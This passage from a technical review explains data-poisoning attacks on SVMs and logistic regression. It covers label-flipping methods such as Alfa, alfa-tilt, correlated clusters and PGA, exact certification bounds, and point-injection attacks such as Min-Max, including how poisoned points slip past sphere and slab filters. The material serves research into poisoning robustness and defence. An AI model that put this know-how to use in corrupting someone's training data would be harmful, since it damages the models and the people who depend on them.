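the new margin minus the clean margin. Against logistic regression, Alfa flips the L points whose margins have fallen most, retrains on the flipped labels, and repeats. Only the classifier in step 4 changes.

The same identity shows what the objective leaves out. For logistic regression it is equal to

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(mᵢ) − ℓ(aᵢ)] + (1/n) Σ qᵢ(mᵢ − aᵢ).

The middle term is the rise in loss on the clean training data. The attacker wants this rise to be large, but Alfa minimises the whole expression, which favours a small one. The attack can still work because the last term falls when the new classifier gives the flipped points low margins under their original labels, and the clean loss goes up only as a side effect of this.

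*Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) derives an equivalent rule for any classifier trained with cross-entropy, the general name for the logistic loss. Its attack, Falfa, starts from a random set of flips instead of zero losses. If the search started from f₀, every coefficient would be zero, so sorting them could not determine which labels to flip.

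The tests of Falfa used neural networks with two hidden layers, not plain logistic regression. Flipping 10% of labels with Falfa lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points over ten datasets, compared with 1.0 for random flips. Flips that the original Alfa had computed against an SVM lowered the same networks' accuracy by an average of 7.4 points. Falfa's main advantage was speed. On the dataset where both attacks were slowest, Falfa took 22 seconds and Alfa took 406.

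An attack on models that train on data from many contributors also ranks points. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the attacker chooses new flips at every training step. The optimal choice for a single step is to score each available point by how far flipping its label would turn the update away from its honest direction, and to flip the highest-scoring points.

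### The first pass flips the furthest points

The zero losses in step 2 are fictitious. No classifier can have zero loss on a point under both labels, because the two hinge losses always add up to at least 2. But they determine where the search begins. With the new losses at zero, the first bracket in kᵢ vanishes and the coefficient becomes

kᵢ = −[ℓ(−aᵢ) − ℓ(aᵢ)],

which is −aᵢ for logistic regression. For the hinge loss it is −2aᵢ when the clean margin is between −1 and 1 and −(aᵢ + 1) above that. In both cases, the larger the clean margin, the lower the coefficient. Alfa's first choice is therefore the L points that lie furthest from the boundary on the correct side.

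Alfa's first pass is almost the same as a much simpler attack called furthest-first, which trains f₀ once and flips the points furthest from its boundary. But furthest-first ignores which side of the boundary a point is on. Alfa's first pass leaves points far on the wrong side until last, because flipping one would give it the label f₀ already predicts.

### Two examples worked by hand

In the earlier four-point SVM, the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 have clean margins of 2, 1, 1 and 2, so with a budget of one flip, the first pass can flip the point at either −2 or 2. If it flips the point at 2, retraining gives a classifier that predicts −1 everywhere, with margins of 1, 1, −1 and −1 under the original labels. The coefficients for the second pass are −1, 0, −4 and −5. The point at 2 still has the lowest coefficient, so the flip doesn't change and the search stops with a classifier that is wrong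 on half of the original labels.

A different flip would have scored better on Alfa's objective. If the attacker flips the point at 1, f₀ has a training objective of 0.55. Retraining gives f(x) = 2x − 3, with an objective of 0.20. The difference is −0.35, compared with −0.30 for the flip at 2. But this classifier puts the boundary at 1.5 and misclassifies only the flipped point under the true labels, an error of 25%. The less harmful flip scores better because a linear classifier can fit the resulting labels perfectly. The attacker does more damage here only because the search got stuck at its first choice, the flip at 2.

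Later passes can also help the attacker a lot. One example is an SVM trained on 20 points with λ = 50. It has no offset, so only the product yx matters, and the table lists each point by that product. The penalty is strong enough for the averaging rule from the previous section to apply, so the weights are the sum of yx divided by 1,000.

| Points | yx | Clean margin | Change in margin after flipping A and B | Change in margin after flipping A and C |
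|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | 0.145 | −0.114 | −0.144 |
| B | (4, −1) | 0.116 | −0.066 | −0.048 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0.087 | −0.078 | −0.112 |
| Nine points | (1, 1) | 0.029 | −0.024 | −0.032 |
| Eight points | (1, −2) | 0.029 | −0.006 | +0.016 |

The products add up to (29, 0), so the clean weights are (0.029, 0), which classify all 20 points correctly. With a budget of two flips, the first pass flips the two points with the largest clean margins, A and B. A flip reverses the sign of a point's contribution, so the new sum is (29, 0) − 2 × (9, 3) = (11, −6). Furthest-first would stop here, with weights of (0.011, −0.006) that still classify every point correctly.

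On the second pass, Alfa compares the changes in margin. C's label has not been flipped, but its margin has fallen further than B's because C lies in a similar direction to A. The sort replaces B with C. The sum becomes (29, 0) − 2 × (8, 8) = (13, −16), and the classifier now misclassifies C and all nine points at (1, 1), an error of 50% from flipping 10% of the labels. A and C have the lowest coefficients again on the third pass, so the search stops. No other pair of flips would misclassify either of the two large groups. Alfa would choose the same two flips if it used logistic regression with the same penalty.

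With a penalty this strong, the objective has a simple meaning. The hinge loss is a straight line over the relevant range, so T(D′, f) is quadratic in w, and Alfa's objective works out to

−(λ/2)‖w′ − w₀‖²,

where w₀ and w′ are the clean and the new weights. Alfa is choosing the flips that move the weights furthest, in any direction. Distance alone says little about harm. Flipping A and B moves the weights 84% as far as flipping A and C does, but it mostly shortens them, and shortening the weights changes no predictions.

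### The 2012 experiments

Xiao and colleagues compared Alfa with three simpler ways of choosing flips: random, furthest-first, and nearest-first, which flips the points closest to the boundary. They describe nearest-first as a model of a thoughtless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong, and furthest-first as a model of a malicious one who mislabels the easy cases.

They attacked linear SVMs and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. A kernel SVM is a linear classifier in a larger set of features that it computes implicitly. With the RBF kernel, the boundary in the original space can curve and even enclose separate regions.

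The first tests flipped 20 labels in artificial data with two features and 100 training points. Alfa raised the error of the RBF SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% when the true boundary was a straight line and from 5.1% to 40.8% when it was a parabola. On the parabolic data, it also turned the boundary of a linear SVM by almost 90 degrees. Random flips hardly changed the error, and nearest-first was the weakest attack.

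The main experiment used 200 training points and 800 test points drawn from each of ten public datasets, with results averaged over 60 repetitions. All SVMs used C = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.005 for 200 points. The table gives the percentage of training labels that each attack had to flip to raise the test error to 50%, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: Alfa | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: Alfa |
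|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
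| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Average | 41.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Choosing which labels to flip is usually more effective than flipping them at random. Against a linear SVM, random flips needed 42% of the labels on average, while Alfa needed 27%. Against an RBF SVM, random flips needed 27% and Alfa needed 11%. The exception is the dna dataset with a linear kernel, where random flips needed slightly fewer labels than either deliberate attack.

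The table omits nearest-first because it was so weak. Against linear SVMs, it needed to flip between 52% and 83% of the labels. A point on the boundary has a hinge loss of 1 under either label, so flipping a point near it barely changes the loss of f₀, and the learned boundary tends to move little. If careless annotators mainly mislabel hard cases, these results suggest that testing an SVM with random flips overstates the harm from their errors.

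Some of the lowest numbers in the table partly reflect a classifier that already had a high error. On connect-4, covtype and ijcnn1, the plotted error of the RBF SVM starts at 35% or more, so an attack had to add at most 15 percentage points to reach 50%. On covtype, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels (about 13 labels) was enough, so Alfa's 2.2% there is weak evidence of its power. The results on dna and satimage are more convincing because the plotted errors start much lower. Alfa needed to flip 17.0% of the labels on dna and 22.3% on satimage, while random flipping needed about 41% and 42%.

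With the RBF kernel, Alfa needed to flip a larger share of the labels on most datasets as the training set grew. On a9a, the share rose from 7.7% with 100 training points to 12.0% with 200 and 14.1% with 300. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant or fell. The low RBF percentages may therefore not hold for training sets of a realistic size.

### Why furthest-first keeps up on linear SVMs

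In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with an RBF kernel, Alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets, at all three training-set sizes. With a linear kernel and 200 training points, furthest-first needed fewer flips than Alfa on a9a, connect-4, letter and seismic, tied with it on gisette, and needed more on the other five. The two strategies' averages were almost identical. Xiao and colleagues write that Alfa flips fewer labels than the other strategies with both kernels, but their figures support this only for the RBF kernel.

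The margin on seismic is only 0.4 percentage points and could be chance. Furthest-first's lead on a9a, connect-4 and letter is less likely to be chance, because it also led on these datasets with 100 and 300 training points. Its lead on connect-4 grew with the size of the training set, from 1.4 percentage points to 3.1 and then 3.8.

The first pass is a likely explanation. Alfa begins with nearly the same flips as furthest-first, and these are already strong against a linear classifier because a distant point with a flipped label has a very large loss. Later passes improve Alfa's objective, which differs from the test error. Sometimes they find flips that do more damage in combination, as in the 20-point example, but they may also replace harmful flips with ones that the classifier can fit more easily, like the flip at 1 in the four-point example. This remains an inference because the published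 results give only the final error, not the error after each pass.

An attacker could guard against the problem with little extra computation. Alfa already trains a new classifier on every pass, so the attacker can measure each classifier's error on the original training labels and keep the set of flips that produces the highest error. If the furthest-first flips are among the candidates, the result will be at least as harmful as furthest-first by that measure.

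With the RBF kernel, by contrast, a training point mainly influences predictions in its own neighbourhood, so flipping a few scattered points far from the boundary may disturb only small areas around them. An effective attack has to flip points that reinforce one another. Alfa's later passes encourage this because a flip lowers the margins of nearby points and makes them the next candidates. The later paper by Xiao and colleagues, which tuned the SVM settings for each dataset and used 500 training points, found the same difference between kernels: furthest-first did rather well against linear SVMs but was not very effective with the RBF kernel. The paper also introduces three alternatives to Alfa, called alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters.

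At large budgets, on a9a, connect-4 and letter with the RBF kernel, furthest-first eventually pushed the error above 50%, which works against the attacker, while Alfa kept it at about 50%. Xiao and colleagues credit this difference to Alfa taking the classifier's reaction into account, while furthest-first considers only the classifier trained on clean data. However, Alfa's objective has no term that aims for 50% error, so the method does not guarantee the same result on other datasets.

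## Can an attacker choose label flips better than Alfa does?

Alfa has two weaknesses that a better attack might avoid. Its objective doesn't measure the classifier's error on the original labels, and its search can get stuck on the first flips it tries. Several other attacks address one or both weaknesses, and the earliest is a year older than Alfa.

### Guided guessing and alfa-tilt

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, generate many candidate sets of flips, train an SVM on each and keep the set that gives the highest test error. Each candidate set depends on two classifiers, the clean SVM and one with random weights. The attack scores every training point by

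vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1sᵢ − 0.1rᵢ

and flips the L points with the lowest scores. Here αᵢ is the weight that SVM training gives to point i. It is 0 if the point's clean margin is above 1, C if the margin is below 1, and somewhere between if the margin is exactly 1. The terms sᵢ and rᵢ are the point's margins under the clean and the random classifier, each scaled so that the largest is 1.

The first term usually makes the attack flip all the points with clean margins above 1 before any others. Among these, it gives priority to points that the random classifier also gets right, so the flips tend to move the boundary away from the random one. Using a new random classifier changes the direction of this movement.

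In their later paper with Biggio, Xiao and colleagues build alfa-tilt from the same guesses. (The paper's 2022 date comes from an online copy; the group's institute lists it under August 2014.) They score each candidate by how far it rotates the boundary, instead of by test error. They use rotation because, if the data spread evenly in all directions around a centre, two boundaries through that centre disagree on a share of the points proportional to the angle between them. A turn of 90 degrees would then change half of all predictions.

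The printed formula has the wrong sign. It maximises the cosine of the angle between the clean weights w₀ and the new weights w′,

cos θ = (w′·w₀) / (‖w′‖ ‖w₀‖),

which is 1 when the boundary has not turned and falls as the angle grows. Maximising it would select the least harmful candidate. Since the paper states that the flips should rotate the boundary as much as possible, the attack has to minimise the cosine. The pseudocode repeats the slip, so anyone implementing alfa-tilt from it needs to reverse the sign.

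With the sign corrected, the angle avoids one fault of Alfa's objective because it does not depend on the length of the weight vector. Alfa's objective can give a high score to flips that mostly shorten the weights, as it did for flipping A and B in the 20-point example from the previous section. The angle is 29 degrees for that pair and 51 degrees for the more harmful pair, A and C. But the formula also leaves out the offset b. In the four-point example, flipping the label at 1 changes f(x) = x into f(x) = 2x − 3, which misclassifies a quarter of the points although the angle is zero.

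### Following the gradient with alfa-cr

Alfa-cr, where "cr" stands for continuous relaxation, lets each label z take any value in a fixed range. The hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − z f(x)), so a label of 0.5 affects the boundary half as strongly as a label of 1, and a label of 0 has no effect. The attacker adjusts the labels in small steps to increase the sum of the retrained SVM's loss on the original labels and its weight penalty. This objective includes the damage term that Alfa leaves out.

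To choose a step, the attacker needs to know how the trained SVM would change if each label changed slightly. Alfa-cr computes this from the structure of the SVM solution, without retraining once per label. Every training point has a margin above, below or exactly equal to 1, and a small enough label change leaves each point in its group. Points with a margin of exactly 1 must therefore stay at 1, which gives one equation per point. The condition that fixes the offset, Σ zᵢαᵢ = 0, gives one more. The unknowns are the changes in b and in the αᵢ of the points with a margin of exactly 1, so there are as many equations as unknowns. Solving them gives the SVM's response to a small change in any label.

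Alfa-cr retrains the SVM after each step. At regular intervals, it turns the labels that have moved furthest from their original values into real flips, allowing one more flip each time until it reaches L flips.

A point with a margin above 1 has zero loss, and a slight change in its label leaves the loss at zero, so the gradient for that label is zero. Alfa-cr therefore starts with points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and it can change a distant point's label only after the boundary has shifted enough to bring that point's margin down to 1. Furthest-first and Alfa, by contrast, start with those distant points. This limitation of Alfa-cr matters less when C is small, because few points then have margins above 1.

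### Growing sets of flips

The fourth attack, correlated clusters, counts errors directly. It starts with a small population of sets, each containing one randomly chosen flip. For each set, it tries a random selection of further changes, trains an SVM on each result and counts the errors on the original training labels. It then makes the most harmful change found across the population, adds the new set to the population and discards the least harmful set. If a set exceeds the budget, the attack reverses one of its flips. It returns the most harmful set it found.

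The 20-point example shows why testing flips in combination helps. No single flip causes a mistake, so an attacker who ranked flips individually by the errors they cause would find all 20 tied. Correlated clusters would detect the jump to 50% error as soon as it tried adding C to a set containing A. That might take several attempts, because it tries each possible addition with probability L/n, which is 10% here.

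The attack takes much more computing time than Alfa. It tests about L changes for every set it creates, and the pseudocode requires at least L rounds, so flipping 100 of 500 labels takes at least 10,000 SVM trainings. Alfa needs one training for each of its few passes. Alfa-cr needs at least 100 trainings for the same number of flips, plus gradient calculations, and alfa-tilt needs one training for each guess.

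### How the four attacks compare

Xiao and colleagues first tested the attacks on two artificial two-feature datasets, one with a straight true boundary and the other with a parabolic one. They flipped 20 of 200 training labels and measured the error on 800 test points. When the SVM's kernel suited the data, the correlated-clusters attack did the most damage. On the parabolic data, it raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. Alfa-cr and alfa-tilt beat Alfa on the straight-boundary data but not on the parabolic data.

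These results also count against earlier theoretical advice to use bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit how much an extreme feature value can influence an SVM. A label flip does not change the features, so the bound gives no protection against it, and a flexible boundary may be easier to distort.

The main experiment tested SVMs tuned by cross-validation on five public datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), each with 500 training and 500 test points. With 20% of the labels flipped, Alfa and its three rivals generally raised the error to nearly 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips barely reached 30%.

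The gap between Alfa and the other attacks was much less consistent. Correlated clusters was especially effective on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel, where it raised the error to almost 50%. On acoustic and ijcnn1, Alfa and alfa-tilt achieved similar results with far less computation. An attacker with enough time could run all four attacks and keep the most harmful flips, because scoring them requires only the training data.

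### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the victim is an SVM. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, although their attacker still has the training data. They first build projected gradient ascent (PGA), an attack on a known model, and then test whether its flips also harm other models. PGA works against SVMs, logistic regression and least-squares SVMs, which minimise the squared loss.

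In PGA, the attacker picks a target classifier w* and maximises the cosine between w* and the weights the victim learns. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker obtains w* by training on the original data with every label reversed. That reverses the clean classifier, so approaching w* means turning as far as possible from w₀. This is alfa-tilt's aim with the correct sign. Zhao and colleagues also treat b as one of the weights, so the cosine also changes when the offset shifts. In the four-point example, their measure gives an angle of 56 degrees for the flip at 1 and 90 degrees for the more harmful flip at 2, whereas Alfa's objective ranked those two the wrong way round.

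PGA starts from random fractional flips and improves them step by step. At each step it flips the labels with the largest fractions, up to the budget, and retrains. Its gradient is cruder than alfa-cr's because it treats every αᵢ in the trained weights w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ as fixed when a label changes, whereas alfa-cr also works out how the αᵢ respond. This simplification takes little computation and applies to all three losses. Against an SVM, PGA's gradient is zero for points with αᵢ = 0, as alfa-cr's is, though random starting points can still lead the search to flip them. Logistic regression has no such points because its loss never reaches zero.

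Zhao and colleagues report that PGA clearly outperformed both Alfa and the best of 50 random sets of flips against SVMs. On W8a, with 10,000 points, PGA cut accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. They measured this accuracy on the training points, not on fresh test data. The resulting 70% error is higher than the 50% that would be best for an indiscriminate attacker. Some of PGA's lead may come from the researchers running it 50 times and keeping the best result.

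They also found that PGA scales better, since Alfa solves two optimisation problems on every pass while PGA trains one classifier. This advantage depends partly on how Alfa is implemented, because a simple sort can replace its linear program when all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit.

In the black-box version, the attacker chooses flips that work against a substitute model and uses them on the victim. The table shows the error, in percent, of two kinds of linear victim on three datasets after 30% of the labels were flipped.

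| Substitute | Australian: SVM | Australian: logistic | Spambase: SVM | Spambase: logistic | Skin: SVM | Skin: logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 60 | 45 | 55 | 53 | 44 | 41 |
| Logistic regression | 45 | 47 | 46 | 52 | 43 | 41 |
| Least-squares SVM | 47 | 46 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 48 |
| Polynomial SVM | 33 | 32 | 26 | 27 | 10 | 40 |
| RBF SVM | 18 | 22 | 17 | 19 | 6 | 10 |

Flips computed against one linear model work well against another, so an attacker who wrongly assumes the victim uses the hinge loss instead of the logistic loss still does almost as much harm. Flips computed against an RBF SVM do much less harm to linear victims. On Skin, they raised the error of an RBF SVM to 62% but that of a linear SVM to only 6%. A plausible reason is that an RBF boundary responds to local clusters of flips, which may pull a straight boundary in conflicting directions.

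The nearest-neighbour results deserve less weight because those victims had an error of about 30% under almost every attack, whichever substitute the attacker used. A model that classifies each training point by its single nearest neighbour, which is the point itself, would reproduce exactly the labels that the attacker had flipped, which were 30% of the total.

### How far are these attacks from the best possible flips?

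The transfer results show that PGA can miss much better flips. On Skin, the flips it computed against a linear SVM gave that SVM an error of 44%, while the same number of flips computed against a least-squares SVM gave the linear SVM an error of 54%. The direct attack therefore fell at least ten points short of the maximum error possible with that budget.

At large budgets, the gap between the heuristics and the best possible flips may not matter, because several heuristics already get close to 50% error with 20% of the labels flipped. The gap is less certain at small budgets. The correlated clusters heuristic reaches 21.75% error with 20 flips out of 200, but nobody knows whether the best 20 flips would reach 22% or 40%. Xiao and colleagues started an exhaustive search in 2012 to get this kind of ground truth, but abandoned it after a month.

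An exact answer is easy to compute in one special case. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider an SVM without an offset and with C so small that every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. This happens when C Σⱼ |xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ 1 for every training point i, with the kernel in place of the dot product for a kernel SVM. The score of a test point t is then proportional to Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·t), and each label flip reverses the sign of one term. To change the prediction with the fewest flips, the attacker flips the labels of the points whose terms support it most, largest first, until the total changes sign.

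The 20-point example satisfies this condition. For a test point at (1, 1), the total is 29, of which A contributes 9, C 7 and B 3. Flipping A and C takes the total to 29 − 2 × 16 = −3, and no single flip is enough. For a test point at (1, −2), the smallest attack takes three flips, B and two of the eight points at (1, −2). These two attacks have no flips in common, so solving each prediction exactly does not solve the indiscriminate problem, in which one set of flips has to work for the whole test set.

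*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves that harder problem exactly for small datasets. It replaces the SVM's training problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, which turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single mixed-integer linear program. The method allows ordinary values of C and any kernel, but the SVM again has no offset. The program has three binary variables for each training label and one for each test point, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

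Most of their experiments used ten labelled points per class from graph datasets such as citation networks, with kernels derived from very wide graph neural networks. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network, an attacker who flipped four of the 20 labels could change any single prediction. But the best single set of four flips left more than 40% of the test predictions unchanged for every graph model the researchers plotted. Estimates made by attacking each test point separately can therefore greatly exaggerate the harm an indiscriminate attacker could do.

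Running Alfa or correlated clusters on such small problems would show how far they fall short of the exact optimum, but researchers have mainly compared these heuristics with one another. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, whose 2025 attack picks the best flips for one training step at a time, list a globally optimal flipping algorithm as a possible next step. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the exact program becomes impractical beyond a few hundred training points, so it remains unknown how close the heuristics come to the best flips for larger SVMs with an ordinary penalty.

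## How does the Min-Max attack construct poisoned points?

An attacker who adds points, unlike one who flips labels, has to decide where to put them. The earliest attack of this kind on SVMs picks a starting position and moves the point step by step to increase the error. Min-Max replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one, whose solution also gives an upper bound on the damage any other attack could do.

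### Gradient ascent on a single point

In Biggio's 2012 attack, the attacker copies a training point and flips the copy's label. The attacker then changes only the copy's features, searching for the position that maximizes the retrained SVM's total hinge loss on a separate validation set. In each round, the attacker retrains the SVM with the copy in its current position, finds the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and moves the copy a short, fixed distance in that direction.

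The attacker finds the direction by solving the same kind of linear equations as the later alfa-cr attack. These equations hold only for small changes, so the steps have to be short.

A single poisoned image raised the error of a linear SVM from 2–5% to 15–20% on pairs of MNIST digits with 100 training images. Much of this effect probably comes from the tiny training set. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four newer attacks on the digits 1 and 7 with far more training images. With 3% poisoned points and no filter, the most harmful attack raised the SVM's error by only 2.4 percentage points.

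Gradient ascent can also stop too early, either at a local maximum or when the point's margin rises above 1, because the point then has no effect on the SVM and the gradient is zero. With a linear SVM, the loss can keep rising as the point moves further away, so the attacker has to limit how far it can move. In Biggio's two-dimensional example, the point ended up in a corner of the permitted box.

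The method is also slow, because each step requires training a new classifier. Koh and colleagues timed an improved version on Enron, a dataset of spam and legitimate email. It took 286 minutes to raise the error to 17%, while their strengthened Min-Max took 28 minutes.

### A shortcut without retraining

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) ask in *The Hammer and the Nut* whether an attack on a linear classifier needs to solve the bilevel problem. Their method, BetaPoisoning, puts wrongly labelled points where the other class is densest. It estimates the density at a position from the distances to that class's known points, and moves the poisoned point towards a maximum of this estimate. It never trains the victim's classifier. It saves more time by building each poisoned point as a weighted sum of a few real ones, so on MNIST it adjusts about 15 weights instead of 784 pixels.

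Cinà and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 400 clean MNIST images. BetaPoisoning did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the victim had little regularisation. It took about 11 seconds, while the gradient attacks took 123 to 168 seconds against an SVM and 261 to 460 seconds against logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, BetaPoisoning took less than 9 seconds and the gradient attack on logistic regression took 1.8 to 4.9 hours.

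The shortcut does not search for the most harmful position. In a two-dimensional illustration in the same paper, the bilevel objective is highest in a very different region from the one BetaPoisoning chooses. BetaPoisoning's points also lie near the centre of the wrong class, so a filter that measures each point's distance from the centre of its labelled class could remove many of them. Its result does not show how much more harm another attack might do.

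### From test loss to a saddle-point problem

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted an attack that respects such filters and a limit on what every other attack could achieve. Write L_c(θ) for the average loss of a classifier θ on the n clean training points, L_p(θ) for its average loss on the εn poisoned ones, and θ̂ for the classifier that the learner trains on both. The attacker would like to maximise the test loss of θ̂. The derivation replaces that quantity in two steps:

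test loss of θ̂ ≈ L_c(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ̂) + ε L_p(θ̂).

The first step assumes that the clean training data resemble the test data closely enough for the two losses to be about equal. The second holds exactly, because the hinge and logistic losses are never negative. The derivation makes a further approximation by assuming that the filter, which restricts training to points inside the feasible set F, removes no clean points.

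The expression on the right is the total training loss divided by n, so it is the quantity that the learner minimises. The attacker's problem becomes

M = max over poisoned sets in F of min over θ of [L_c(θ) + ε L_p(θ)].

This is a saddle-point problem, in which one side tries to raise a function and the other tries to lower it. Alfa also merges the attacker's and learner's objectives into one, but both sides minimise it.

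Steinhardt and colleagues limit the size of the weights by requiring ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ for a fixed ρ. Koh and colleagues instead add the usual penalty, (λ(1 + ε)/2)‖θ‖², to the expression. The factor 1 + ε appears because the learner averages over n(1 + ε) points, while the expression divides by n.

### Swapping the minimum and the maximum

In M, the attacker moves first and the learner responds to the finished dataset. If the learner had to commit to θ first, the attacker could respond to that choice, which can only help the attacker. Therefore

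M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = L_c(θ) + ε × (the highest loss of any point in F under θ).

The swap makes the attacker's part much easier. Once θ is fixed, the poisoned points no longer influence one another through the learner, so the attacker can search for the single worst position and put all of them there, instead of searching over whole datasets.

The inequality does not need a convex loss, but the rest of the method does. The maximum of several convex functions is convex, so with a convex loss U is convex whatever the shape of F, even if F contains only whole-number word counts. Gradient steps therefore approach the global minimum of U. M also assumes that the learner finds the θ with the lowest training loss. A neural network might instead settle in a poor local minimum, and an attacker could try to steer it there. Min-Max might still produce useful attacks on such a model,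 but U would no longer bound the damage.

### The algorithm

One run of Min-Max works as follows:

1. Start with θ = 0 and an empty poisoned set.
2. Find the point in F, with its label, that has the highest loss under θ.
3. Use that loss to compute U(θ), and remember the lowest value so far, U*.
4. Take a gradient step on θ that lowers L_c(θ) + ε × (the loss of the new point), and scale θ back if its length exceeds ρ.
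5. Add the point to the poisoned set and return to step 2 until the set holds εn points.

Step 4 simulates a learner trying to fit the poisoned points, and step 2 repeatedly finds the point that this learner currently fits worst. The attack takes one gradient step for each added point instead of fully retraining the model. It also chooses each point's label, by finding the worst point for each label and keeping the one with the higher loss. With gradient ascent, the attacker must fix the labels in advance because a label cannot be adjusted in small steps.

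At θ = 0 every point has a hinge loss of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary. Koh and colleagues describe a version that runs some rounds before it starts keeping points, which avoids keeping points chosen against a barely trained classifier.

### The worst point under a sphere filter

How hard step 2 is depends on F. Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters built around the class centres μ₊ and μ₋, the average positions of the positive and negative points. The sphere filter keeps a point with label y if it lies within a distance r_y of its class centre:

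‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The highest loss belongs to the point with the lowest margin, yθ·x. Starting from the centre, the quickest way to lower the margin is to move directly against yθ, and the filter allows a distance of r_y. The worst point is therefore

x = μ_y − y r_y θ/‖θ‖,

and its hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − yθ·μ_y + r_y‖θ‖).

These formulas leave out the offset b, which does not change which x is worst for a given label. Suppose μ₊ = (2, 0), r = 3 and θ = (1, 0). The worst positive point is (2, 0) − 3 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0). Its margin is −1 and its loss is 2.

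The same step works for logistic regression. Both the hinge loss and the logistic loss fall as the margin rises, so the point with the lowest margin has the highest loss under either. At (−1, 0), the logistic loss is log(1 + e) = 1.31. Only the gradient step differs. With the hinge loss, any point with a margin below 1 contributes its full feature vector to the gradient, while with the logistic loss the point at (−1, 0) contributes 73% of it.

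A small dataset shows a whole run. Put 20 clean points at (2, 0) with label +1 and 20 at (−2, 0) with label −1, and let ε = 0.3, so the attacker adds 12 points. Use the same radius for both classes, no penalty and a step size of 0.1. If the first arbitrary choice is (−1, 0) with label +1, θ always has the form (w, 0). For w between 0 and 1, the clean loss is max(0, 1 − 2w) and the worst loss is 1 + w, which gives

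U = max(0, 1 − 2w) + 0.3(1 + w).

For the first four values of w, which are 0, 0.17, 0.34 and 0.51, U is 1.30, 1.01, 0.72 and 0.453. The lowest possible value of U is 0.45, at w = 0.5. Training an SVM on the 40 clean and 12 poisoned points also gives w = 0.5 and a combined loss of 0.45, so no attack within this sphere could force a higher combined loss.

### Adding a slab

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. It keeps a point if

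|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y,

where μ₋y is the centre of the other class and s_y is a threshold. In the example, μ₊ − μ₋ = (4, 0), so a threshold of 4 keeps positive points whose first feature is between 1 and 3. The poisoned point (−1, 0) no longer gets through. Under θ = (1, 0), every positive point that does get through has a margin of at least 1 and a loss of zero.

The attacker can still move a point at right angles to the line between the centres, because the slab does not restrict those directions and the sphere allows a fairly long move in any one of them. Under θ = (1, 1), for example, the positive point (1, −2.83) passes both filters and has a loss of 2.83. Data with thousands of features has thousands of such directions.

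With both filters in place, the attacker finds the worst point for each label by minimising a linear function over the part of the sphere that lies inside the slab. This is a small convex problem, but its solution no longer has one simple formula.

### Why one run gives both an attack and a bound

Step 3 of the algorithm collects upper bounds, because U(θ) is at least M for every θ. The finished poisoned set supplies a lower bound. Write A for the lowest combined loss that a learner can reach on the clean data plus this particular poison. M is the maximum over all poisoned sets, so

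A ≤ M ≤ U*.

If A and U* are close together, the attack is nearly the best possible for the combined loss.

A result from online learning bounds the gap. In online learning, a learner must choose θₜ before seeing the loss function for round t. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ in hindsight. In Min-Max, the loss function for round t is the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that round's poisoned point. Since that point is the worst one for θₜ, the learner's loss in the round is U(θₜ).

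Now average these loss functions over all εn rounds. The clean loss appears in every round and stays as it is, while the losses on the individual poisoned points average to εL_p(θ). The result is the combined loss on the finished dataset, and its minimum is A. The average regret is therefore the average of U(θₜ) minus A. The lowest value of U cannot exceed the average, so

U* − A ≤ average regret.

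With a suitable step size, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T = εn is the number of rounds. When the limit on ‖θ‖ keeps taking effect, the average regret can shrink as fast as log(T)/T. The true gap may be much smaller than the regret. In the 12-point run, U* and A are both 0.45, but U averages 0.61, so the average regret is 0.16.

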